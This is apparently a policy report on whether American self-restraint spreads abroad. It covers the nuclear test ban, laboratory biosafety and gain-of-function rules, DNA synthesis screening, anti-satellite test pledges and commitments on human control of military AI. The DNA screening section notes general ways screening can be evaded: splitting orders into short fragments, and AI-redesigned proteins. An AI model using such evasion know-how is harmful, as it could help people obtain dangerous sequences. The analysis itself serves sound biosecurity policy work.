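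In October 1999 the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which needed a two-thirds majority for approval. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect small explosions and that old American warheads would stay reliable without tests. The leaders of Britain, France and Germany had publicly urged the Senate to approve the treaty.

The norm against nuclear testing survived the US Senate's rejection of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. Russia ratified the treaty eight months later. Indonesia had said it would wait for the United States to ratify, but it ratified in 2012 anyway. Neither India nor Pakistan has announced a test since 1998, and North Korea is the only country to have tested openly this century.

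This is evidence against the strong form of the claim if a state has to ratify a treaty before it can influence others. It is weaker evidence if a formal policy of restraint is enough, because the United States had one and other governments could see that it was complying. Nobody knows whether the norm against testing would have survived if the United States had kept testing.

Each nuclear power also had its own reasons not to test. A test would have given its rivals an excuse to resume testing, and a worldwide network of monitoring stations made a large explosion almost impossible to hide. The United States had a particularly strong interest in keeping the pause, because countries that had tested far less would have more to learn from new tests.

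Much later, in November 2023, Vladimir Putin withdrew Russia's ratification and said that he was mirroring the American position. The Senate's decision may have been more a convenient justification than a cause, since Russia was at war in Ukraine and wanted to put pressure on the West. But if the Senate had ratified the treaty, he would not have had that justification.

On 30 October 2025 Donald Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. China urged the United States to keep its testing moratorium. Although the American threat to abandon restraint was ambiguous, Putin responded within a week by ordering his officials to draw up proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests, while saying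 that Russia would not test unless others did.

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear explosion in June 2020. China denied it, and the head of the test-ban organisation said its monitoring network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged explosion. The test-ban treaty allows members to request an inspection of a suspected test site, but only once it is in force, and it is not in force because several states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

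## American laboratory safety rules and their adoption abroad

University scientists and private companies do most of the world's genetic research, whereas governments run nuclear tests. Safety rules for genetic research can therefore spread from one laboratory or firm to another without a treaty. The United States has issued such rules for recombinant DNA (which joins genetic material from different organisms), for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and for the sale of made-to-order DNA.

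### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to insert DNA from one organism into a bacterium that would copy it. They mostly used *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Some biologists worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments until they had discussed the danger.

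Scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA research. About 150 people came, including 52 scientists from 15 other countries. The conference's final report recommended matching the precautions for each experiment to its perceived risk, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this advice into guidelines in June 1976.

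The guidelines combined two kinds of protection. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory where staff worked carefully, to P4, a sealed suite with airlocks. Biological containment depended on the bacterium. EK1 was a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 was a strain so weak that no more than one cell in 100 million should perpetuate the inserted DNA outside the laboratory, and EK3 was a similar strain that had also passed tests in animals. More of one protection could make up for less of the other, so a scientist copying monkey DNA could use either an EK2 strain in a P4 laboratory or an EK3 strain in a P3 laboratory. The guidelines banned a few experiments, including any that deliberately released altered organisms into the environment.

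The NIH has no general power to regulate laboratories, so it could enforce the guidelines only by withholding grant money. Other federal agencies adopted them for their own researchers, but bills to extend them to private industry failed in Congress. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) treats the first guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. Scientists did raise the alarm and shape the rules, but their universities also risked losing grants if they broke them.

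Britain developed its own rules at the same time. Berg's letter prompted an official working party under Lord Ashby, which reported in January 1975, a month before Asilomar. A second working party began that year and published a code of practice in August 1976, two months after the American guidelines. The British code relied more on physical containment than the American guidelines did, and a national committee that included trade unionists advised on individual experiments. British law went further than the American guidelines from 1978, when it required all laboratories, including those of private companies, to notify the authorities of such experiments.

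West Germany's 1978 guidelines followed the American model more closely and, like the American rules, were binding only on federally funded research. Japan also drew on the American guidelines in 1979.

Contacts among scientists help explain why these governments wrote rules. The British inquiry began in response to a letter from American biologists, when the American government had no rules to copy. Sydney Brenner, who worked in Cambridge and helped organise Asilomar, later devised the method that British regulators used to assess risk. American grants do not explain the rules. The NIH funded some laboratories abroad, but its policy let them follow their own country's rules if it had any. The American guidelines probably mattered most as a detailed draft that other countries could adapt.

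Soviet biologists also attended Asilomar. Their government was using genetic engineering to develop weapons, in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. Containment rules protected laboratory workers in both countries, and a government could follow them without giving up any weapons.

Experiments continued without serious accidents, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines from January 1979. Scientists elsewhere did not want to work under stricter rules than their American competitors, and other countries soon relaxed their rules too. The European Commission had proposed a binding directive in 1978, but its later draft (European Commission, 1980) only recommended that member states make laboratories notify a national or regional authority before starting work. The final text, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Recommendation of 30 June 1982 concerning the registration of work*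 (1982), presented biological research as a contribution to economic growth.

By then companies wanted to use altered organisms in factories and fields, which the Asilomar rules had not covered. About eighty experts from OECD countries, led by a British chairman, spent three years on a report, according to Ilnicka-Olejniczak (1993). biosafety.be's *Biosafety worldwide* describes the report's main aim as securing the commercial development of the technique while protecting health and the environment. The OECD adopted recommendations based on the report in 1986. Developers were to test organisms first in the laboratory, then in the greenhouse, then in small field trials and finally in large ones.

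The agreement on testing did not extend to legislation. The OECD report found no scientific basis for laws aimed specifically at recombinant DNA, and in 1986 the United States decided to rely on its existing laws. The European Community nevertheless passed two directives on genetically modified organisms in 1990. European and American regulators then fought for years over modified crops, although they had started from much the same laboratory rules.

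### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability. Most of it is harmless, but experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease are controversial. In 2011, two NIH-funded teams, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets.

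Leading flu researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments in January 2012. When they ended their pause a year later, they said that scientists in the United States, and scientists abroad with American funding, should wait for a decision from the US government. American policy could therefore delay an American-funded experiment in Rotterdam without the Dutch government's agreement.

In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the Obama administration paused new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It asked researchers with other funding to pause voluntarily. The Trump administration lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a framework under which the health department reviewed the riskiest proposals one by one. A broader policy, issued in May 2024, was due to take effect on 6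 May 2025.

The day before, Donald Trump signed an executive order replacing it. The order stopped federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. In *Gain-of-Function Is Back*, Renz, a partisan critic of this research, points out that the order suspended federally funded projects at home until officials had written a new policy, but did not ban such work there.

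That policy, released in July 2026, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at home or abroad but allows borderline projects to go ahead after a review that includes an independent body, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who welcomes the policy, notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that it forbids recreating the 1918 flu virus and making "mirror" organisms, whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones. Even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording could complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

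Some other states regulate overlapping research, but their rules are not copies of the American ones. In 2009, five years before the American pause, Canada passed a law requiring laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens to have a licence, whoever funds them. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could publish his results. Germany's ethics council recommended legislation in 2014, but the country's scientific organisations set up their own system of ethics committees. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, requires researchers to register riskier biotechnology projects or get them approved. The German and Dutch governments were reacting to the ferret experiments, as Washington was, and the Chinese law followed the outbreak of Covid-19. Shared alarm over such events explains these measures at least as well as the American example does.

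The United States has had more direct influence through its grants, though it has not always enforced their conditions well. NIH money reached the Wuhan Institute of Virology through EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly, as its grant required, that a modified bat coronavirus had made mice sicker than the original virus. EcoHealth disputed this. In 2023 the US health department barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years.

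The 2026 policy gives some foreign laboratories a reason to improve their oversight. In countries that are not "of concern", funders must consider whether an institution can provide adequate oversight, so a laboratory that wants American money has to show that it can. A Chinese laboratory has no such incentive if it would remain ineligible however much it improved. By cutting off its funding, the United States has also given up the chance to attach conditions to the money.

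### How a company checks a DNA order

Scientists can order specific stretches of DNA online. In 2002 researchers in New York State showed that someone could use DNA ordered this way to build a working poliovirus without a sample of the virus. Companies that sell DNA can reduce this risk by checking the customer and the sequence. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the method that the American government recommended in 2010.

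The company first verifies the customer's identity, checks foreign customers against lists of sanctioned people, and looks for warning signs, such as an unusual delivery arrangement. It then compares the order with a public database of known sequences to catch any dangerous stretch of 200 DNA letters inside a longer order.

The software also compares the proteins that the DNA could produce. Cells read DNA three letters at a time, and several three-letter groups can stand for the same protein building block, so a customer could change many letters and still get the same protein. Reading can start at the first, second or third letter on either of DNA's two strands, so the software checks six possible translations.

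A DNA company should investigate an order further if its closest match comes from a pathogen or toxin that the government controls. The company should ask what the customer wants the DNA for and contact the FBI if the answers are worrying. Flagging only the closest match avoids many false alarms, because harmless organisms share genes with dangerous ones, but it works less well for a sequence unlike anything in nature. In 2025, researchers from Microsoft and several DNA companies showed that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that some screening tools missed them. The updated software still missed about 3% of them.

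### Industry rules and government rules

Companies started screening before any government asked them to. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter had a company send a 78-letter piece of the smallpox genome to a house in London. Seven firms formed a consortium that summer, partly to get sensible regulation in place before something went wrong. On 3 November 2009 a group of German firms completed a code of conduct. Five other companies, including the German firm GeneArt, then founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and announced a common screening protocol eight days before the American government published its draft guidance.

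The American guidance of 2010 influenced later versions of the protocol. The consortium said its 2017 version would help firms comply with the guidance, and it revised the protocol again in 2024 to fit newer American policy. But the guidance cannot have given these companies the original idea, and some people in the industry thought it was weaker than what companies already did.

That newer policy was stricter. Guidance from 2023 lowered the minimum length for screening from 200 letters to 50, and covered RNA and benchtop machines that let laboratories make their own DNA. President Biden then ordered agencies to make screening a condition of research funding. Under his administration's 2024 framework, federally funded scientists were to buy only from companies that screened, starting on 26 April 2025. The 50-letter standard was due to follow in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework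 to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

Trump's order of 5 May 2025 withdrew this framework too, nine days after its planned start. Officials had 90 days to replace it but took 18 months, and in the meantime some American researchers were unsure which rules applied.

Other governments and standards bodies had already taken up the idea. In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes voluntary technical standards, published a standard that included screening for sequences of 50 letters or more. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American agency, led the US advisory group for this work. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024, a month after the final American framework. The British guidance closely resembles the American guidance of 2023, with small differences such as asking customers to update their details every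 18 months.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) attributes the pattern of adoption partly to informal networks among officials in these countries. Such contacts make imitation easy, but a British document citing American policy as a reason would be stronger evidence of American influence.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would go much further. It would require every business that sells synthetic DNA in the EU to conduct screening, with fines of up to 5% of global annual revenue. The United States had no framework in force at the time, so the Commission was not following an American legal requirement, although American guidance had helped define what screening involves.

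### Screening rules in November 2026

The White House issued its replacement DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. People and institutions with federal life sciences funding will have to buy DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must use screening software that NIST has verified, and the machines must refuse any job that the software has not authorised. A violation by one researcher can count against their whole university.

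No federal statute requires DNA companies to screen their orders. Two bipartisan bills were pending in November 2026. One of them, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. The table shows the rules elsewhere, as Mehta and Hopkins describe them.

| Place | Measure | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
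| United States | Policy of November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding and their suppliers |
| Britain | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody; it is voluntary |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, with adoption expected in 2027 | All sellers and manufacturers, if it passes |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill, stalled over other provisions | Private companies, if it passes |
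| China and India | No national screening policy | Nobody, though some large Chinese firms screen voluntarily |

The American policy leaves gaps even at home. About a quarter of the country's research on human pathogens has no federal funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, quotes Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who warns that someone could order many pieces of DNA shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not those already in laboratories.

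Many companies want a law requiring that synthetic DNA orders be screened. Gammack, whose firm sells synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that "companies do not usually ask the government to regulate them." Screening costs money and delays orders, and a competitor that skips it may win the sale. American firms bound by the law against foreign bribery had similar complaints about their rivals. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening. They gave up little by signing, because the burden would fall mainly on DNA companies.

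### Customers in places without a screening rule

A customer in a country without a screening rule may still have their orders screened, depending on the supplier. Members of the industry consortium promise to screen every order. They include BGI and Tsingke, two of China's largest providers, which joined although China did not require it.

There is less evidence of screening outside the consortium. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known providers have publicly identifiable screening. Others may screen without advertising it. In interviews across 15 African countries, researchers described little or no screening by the companies they used. The funder Sentinel Bio wants to keep some uncertainty about which companies might let a dangerous order through. *Our work to secure the bioscience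 supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a target of more than 80% of companies screening both orders and customers by 2030.

Companies that promise to screen orders may still fill dangerous ones. In a test published in 2024, Esvelt and two colleagues ordered disguised fragments from which someone could reconstruct the 1918 flu virus. Of 38 companies, 36 supplied them, including 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test. The consortium called the study misleading, saying the companies knew the orders were connected with well-known MIT laboratories. If so, the test is weaker evidence of how they would treat a stranger, but it still shows that splitting an order into pieces can get around sequence checks.

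Mehta and Hopkins expect the size of the American market to lead foreign suppliers to follow American rules. American buyers account for 30% to 40% of synthetic DNA purchases worldwide, and a Chinese or European company that wants to sell to federally funded laboratories will need certification. They estimate that binding American rules could reduce risk from about half of global orders. But the current policy does not require suppliers to screen their private customers, and a company that sells nothing to American grantees can ignore it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts China's share of the world's DNA providers at about 34%, so a customer turned away by an American company might have many other suppliers to try.

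### Why screening spread less fully than containment

Containment and screening both spread without a treaty because scientists and firms had their own reasons to adopt them. Laboratory workers are usually the first to catch an escaped germ. A DNA company can break the law by supplying certain sequences to the wrong customer, and a disaster traced to one company would hurt the whole industry. Scientists and firms could also copy a written protocol without waiting for their governments to negotiate.

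A laboratory with good containment protects its staff and neighbours even if a laboratory abroad is careless, but screening DNA orders protects the public much less if a dangerous customer can go to another seller. Companies that screen bear the cost, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. As DNA gets cheaper, expert review takes up a growing share of the price. Voluntary screening has therefore spread more among large firms with reputations to protect than among small sellers in countries where no regulator or funder asks for it.

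The United States shaped British guidance and an international standard on screening without ever having required its own companies to screen. This is some evidence against the claim that a state without rules at home has no influence abroad. But the guidance and the standard were also voluntary, so the case does not show that Washington could persuade other governments to pass binding laws while it has none.

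ChinaTalk proposes putting screening on the agenda of US-China AI talks because it is narrow, fairly easy to verify and cheap for AI developers. If Congress passed one of the pending bills first, Chinese negotiators could no longer object that Washington was asking for a rule it did not impose on its own companies.

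## American pledges on anti-satellite tests and military AI

The United States set limits on anti-satellite missiles and military AI for its own armed forces first and then invited other states to accept them, the reverse of its approach to DNA screening. Dozens of governments accepted the limits, but China and Russia, whose weapons worried Washington most, mostly did not.

### Why destroying a satellite harms everyone

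A direct-ascent anti-satellite missile flies up from Earth and hits a satellite passing overhead. Satellites in low orbit travel at more than seven kilometres a second, so the impact breaks the target into fragments that keep orbiting at high speed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* counts more than 1.2 million pieces of debris larger than a centimetre in orbit, any of which could do catastrophic damage in a collision.

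Nobody can remove the debris from an anti-satellite test, and how long it stays in orbit depends mainly on altitude. In 2008 the United States destroyed one of its failed spy satellites in a very low orbit, and the fragments soon fell back into the atmosphere. China's January 2007 test took place much higher, at about 865 kilometres. It produced more than 3,500 trackable pieces, and over 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* (2025).

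Debris from an anti-satellite test threatens the testing state's own satellites as much as anyone else's. Russia's test in November 2021 added more than 1,800 trackable pieces, and in June 2022 the International Space Station, with Russian cosmonauts aboard, had to move to avoid one. A state with many satellites therefore has a selfish reason to stop testing, whatever its rivals do, and the United States had more than any other state.

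### What the pledge cost

On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would conduct no more destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022), the United States was the first country to make this commitment and wanted others to join it so that it would become an international norm. Russia, China and India were the only other states that had destroyed a satellite with such a missile.

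The United States gave up very little by pledging to limit its anti-satellite missile tests. Panda and Silverstein (2022), in *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift*, point out that the pledge largely formalized what had been American practice since 2008. It does not stop the country from developing these missiles, using them in a war, or testing them against an imaginary target, which makes no debris.

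A state with good missile defences has little need for anti-satellite tests, because the same interceptors can hit satellites. Satellites are easier targets than warheads because they follow predictable paths and do not release decoys. The United States continues to test interceptors against ballistic missiles. The Federation of American Scientists argues that Washington would almost certainly not have made the pledge if it had doubted its ability to disrupt enemy satellites in wartime.

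The pledge was weak evidence of peaceful intentions, because a government preparing to fight in space could also have made it. It was better evidence that the United States would keep this particular promise, because others could detect a violation. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) quotes a State Department statement calling the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties". Several governments and companies track objects in orbit and would soon notice a new cloud of debris from a test. They had no comparable way to detect a violation of Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons.

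### Who made the same pledge

The number of states with the pledge grew quickly for about eighteen months and then almost stopped.

| Date | States with the pledge, including the United States |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | 1 |
| Early December 2022 | 10 |
| October 2023 | 37 |
| November 2024 | 38 |
| January 2025 | 38 |

Canada followed in May 2022 and New Zealand in July. Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea joined that autumn, then Switzerland and Australia. France became the ninth country to follow shortly before the UN vote in December, according to Breaking Defense's *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote* (2022). Most of the growth in 2023 came from a joint commitment by European Union members. Finnemore and Sikkink put the rough threshold for a norm cascade at a third of all states, which would be about 64.

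There is unusually direct evidence that the American pledge moved some of these governments, which supports the weak claim. An official from a Western state told Sooi that the pledge had led their country to make a similar commitment shortly afterwards (*Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests*, 2023). SpaceNews reported that New Zealand's foreign minister said her country would "join this declaration and make the same commitment".

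Russia's test had alarmed all these governments, which may explain part of their response. The UN had also decided in 2021 to set up a working group on threats in space, which first met a few weeks after Harris's speech. Canada had opposed the deliberate creation of debris for almost 40 years. These states might have supported a ban without the United States, but they took the form of their pledges, and probably the timing, from the American pledge.

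They also had no tests to stop, since New Zealand had neither built an anti-satellite missile nor planned to, and Germany had never tested one. A Philippine official told Sooi that the states with the capability should be the ones to declare a moratorium. The pledges by France and Japan mean rather more, because Panda and Silverstein named both among the American partners that had the basic technology to develop such a weapon quickly. The American pledge may have done more to keep other states from testing than to restrain the four that already had.

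### The General Assembly vote of December 2022

On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution calling on all states to make the commitment, with 155 votes in favour, nine against and nine abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing*, 2022). Russia, China, Iran, Syria, Belarus, Cuba, Nicaragua, Bolivia and the Central African Republic voted against. India and Pakistan were among the abstainers.

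A state could vote for the resolution without accepting any limit itself. Ten months after the vote, at least 118 of the 155 supporters had not made the pledge. A South African official told Sooi that a resolution with three short operative paragraphs was easy to support, but that many developing countries lacked the legal and technical advice needed to make a national commitment. The official also resented the sense that developed states were telling others not to reach milestones they had already reached themselves. Audrey Schaffer, who directed space policy at the White House's National Security Council, admitted that the 155 votes were "not enough" to establish the norm and that many more states had to make the commitment.

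Russia and China had joined five other governments in calling the pledge "a step in the right direction" but "insufficient". They wanted a binding treaty against weapons in space and had their own draft. The United States had long opposed that draft, partly because it lacked strong means of checking compliance. Chinese diplomats suggested that the United States was seeking an advantage under the guise of arms control. A Russian expert told Sooi there was always a concern that the pledge was a "cunning plan" to take a capability from Russia while the United States kept its own. The expert also asked whether anyone would distinguish an anti-satellite test from a missile defence test.

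These objections suited two governments that did not want to be bound, but there was a real weakness in the offer. The United States had already learned what it needed from its own tests and could keep practising with interceptors. A pledge that also restricted interceptor tests would have addressed Russia's question, but it would have required the United States to give up something it valued.

India, which destroyed one of its own satellites in 2019, abstained. It has long said that it prefers a legally binding agreement. It had not made the pledge by October 2023, and neither had Russia or China.

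These three states may still be more reluctant to test than they were. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) lists no new destructive test among its main developments. But such tests were already rare before any state pledged not to conduct them. Eleven years passed between the American test in 2008 and the Indian one in 2019, so a gap of a few years after 2022 is poor evidence of a norm.

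### A Russian pledge with almost as many followers

In 2004, before the American pledge on anti-satellite tests, Russia promised not to be the first to place weapons in outer space and invited other spacefaring countries to do the same. Secure World Foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023) counts 37 countries with the Russian pledge as of October 2025, and its latest count for the American one is 38. The General Assembly also endorsed the Russian idea in 2014, by 126 votes to four with 46 abstentions. The United States voted against it.

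The foundation also reports evidence that Russia may have tested weapons in orbit in 2017, 2019 and 2021. If so, a state can attract followers to a pledge even when its own conduct casts doubt on that pledge. Washington and Moscow each made a binding commitment for themselves and attracted nearly 40 governments, but neither persuaded the other. American officials regard their own pledge as an emerging norm and dismiss Russia's, although the two pledges cannot be distinguished by their number of followers.

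American policy has since given the sceptics more evidence. In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered a missile defence system, later named Golden Dome, that is to include interceptors stationed in orbit. Raju (2026), in *Space security governance*, writes that this would be the first time a state had openly deployed weapons in orbit. Later in 2025 the United States and Israel were the only states to vote against the General Assembly's annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space. Orbital interceptors would not break the 2022 pledge, which covers only missiles launched from Earth, but the plan makes it harder to present the pledge as a sign of general restraint.

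### Directive 3000.09

The United States adopted a policy on autonomous weapons long before most other governments did. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. It requires the armed forces to design such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

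The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Under the version the department issued in January 2023, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or specify how much human judgement is appropriate.

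These officials must confirm that the weapon will work as intended in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat it. It must complete an attack within the time and area the commander has set, or else stop or get further instructions from its operator. The officials also check that the weapon is protected against tampering, that training is adequate and that a legal review has been done. The 2023 version added the department's ethical principles for AI.

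The main exemption from the senior review covers systems that defend a ship or base against sudden or massed attacks while a person supervises and can intervene. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive counts as domestic adoption, but it is hard to judge how much the United States gives up by following it. The required reviews delay a programme and let senior officials stop it, but the directive does not ban any weapon in advance, and a later administration can rewrite it. Other governments can read the directive but not the reviews, so they cannot tell how strictly officials apply it.

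### The Political Declaration of 2023

Three weeks after revising the directive, the United States began promoting its approach to other countries. At a summit in The Hague in February 2023, the State Department presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It published a revised text that November, with a first group of states endorsing the declaration.

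The declaration closely follows American policy. Under the ethical principles that the Defense Department adopted in 2020, the armed forces should take steps to minimise unintended bias, give each AI system a well-defined use and test it for that use throughout its life. The principles also call for auditable methods and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration repeats all of this, often in nearly the same words. It also calls for senior officials to oversee the most consequential uses, including weapons, much as the directive does.

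The United States therefore had to change almost nothing at home, and it could offer a finished text based on its existing rules. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but China, Russia and India had not.

These governments accepted American wording by endorsing the declaration, which is a kind of influence, but it is much less clear that their armed forces did anything new. The NATO members among them had already agreed on similar principles in October 2021. The declaration has no legal force, and endorsing states do not have to report what they have done or let anyone check.

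### The summits after The Hague

The Netherlands had called the Hague summit to discuss military AI more widely. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, supported its modest call for responsible use. The hosts had not invited Russia. At the next summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 governments, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more specific "blueprint for action".

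In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit on military AI, in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China declined. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Governments wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remained free, which is also the argument that opponents of going first would make.

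The American refusal weakens the case that domestic rules are the main source of influence. The United States had had its own rules for more than thirteen years, but a new administration had less interest in persuading other countries to accept any. Adopting rules at home can give diplomats something to promote, but it doesn't oblige their government to keep promoting it. A group of capable military powers was still prepared to sign at the summit without the United States, though neither of the two countries that lead in AI signed.

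### Votes on autonomous weapons

The United States has had even less control over the debate at the UN. In December 2023 the General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to four, with 11 abstentions. The United States voted in favour, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. The resolution asked the secretary-general to collect states' views and did not commit any state to a ban.

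Many of the resolution's supporters want a binding treaty, but American governments have consistently preferred voluntary commitments based on existing law. The disagreement became open in November 2025, when the Assembly's disarmament committee voted on a further resolution. 156 states voted for it and five voted against, including the United States and Russia.

Over two years, American support for the resolutions disappeared, but the majority in favor stayed about the same size. Most governments had evidently formed their view independently of the United States. The majority, in turn, could not make the United States or Russia accept a treaty.

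Since 2018 China has said that it would support a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them very narrowly, as weapons that humans cannot stop once they have started and that can learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so China could accept this ban and keep most of the weapons it is likely to build.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

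The only commitment on military AI that China has clearly shared with the United States concerns nuclear weapons. In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

The United States, Britain and France seem to have worked out together their commitment to keep nuclear weapons under human control, which makes it hard to credit any one of them with leading the others. A British policy paper promised in June 2022 that human political control of the country's nuclear weapons would continue whatever use it made of AI. That summer the three governments made a joint commitment in a paper for the conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Pentagon had already sent Congress a classified version of its review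 in March, so American officials had settled their policy before either paper appeared.

The United States then tried to extend its pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions to its rivals. The February 2023 draft of the Political Declaration asked every state to do the same, but the final text left out this request. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to make the same pledge as the United States, Britain and France.

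On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included a sentence saying so in the summaries they issued after the meeting, so the affirmation does not depend on the American account alone. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, incorrectly calls it an agreement that the two leaders signed.

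The order of events seems to support the case for going first. The United States stated the policy, two allies followed, and an American official asked China to do the same, which it did six months later. But no known Chinese document cites the American policy as a reason, and China had reasons of its own. The Communist Party insists on tight control over its armed forces, and no leader has an obvious interest in letting a machine start a nuclear war. If Xi already intended to keep the decision in human hands, he gave up nothing by saying so.

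The Lima statement is also narrower than the American policy. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the American policy also covers the actions that inform a president's decision. Under the Lima statement, an AI system could analyse radar and satellite data, conclude that an attack was under way and recommend a response, and a leader with ten minutes to decide would still formally be in control. American policy requires a human to take part in that earlier stage, but the two presidents did not say whether Chinese policy does.

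### What Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also runs the separate dialogue with China on civilian frontier AI, told CNBC that the two leaders had reached a much broader understanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* both report the interview.

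Bessent described the understanding in three ways that differ in meaning. He said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. Under the first, a ship's automatic defences could not fire at an incoming missile until a person agreed, which is stricter than the American directive. The last would require little of either country, since generals already order offensives, and a general could still leave drones to choose every target.

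The Chinese account is vaguer. The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026) cites the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination on AI to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports his words in much the same form. Xi does not mention weapons or military decisions in either report, so his statement is compatible with what Bessent described but does not confirm it.

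The only source for the military understanding is therefore one American official, who accompanied the president on the trip and called the understanding a major achievement of it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The Lima statement had little detail, but both governments endorsed the same commitment in it.

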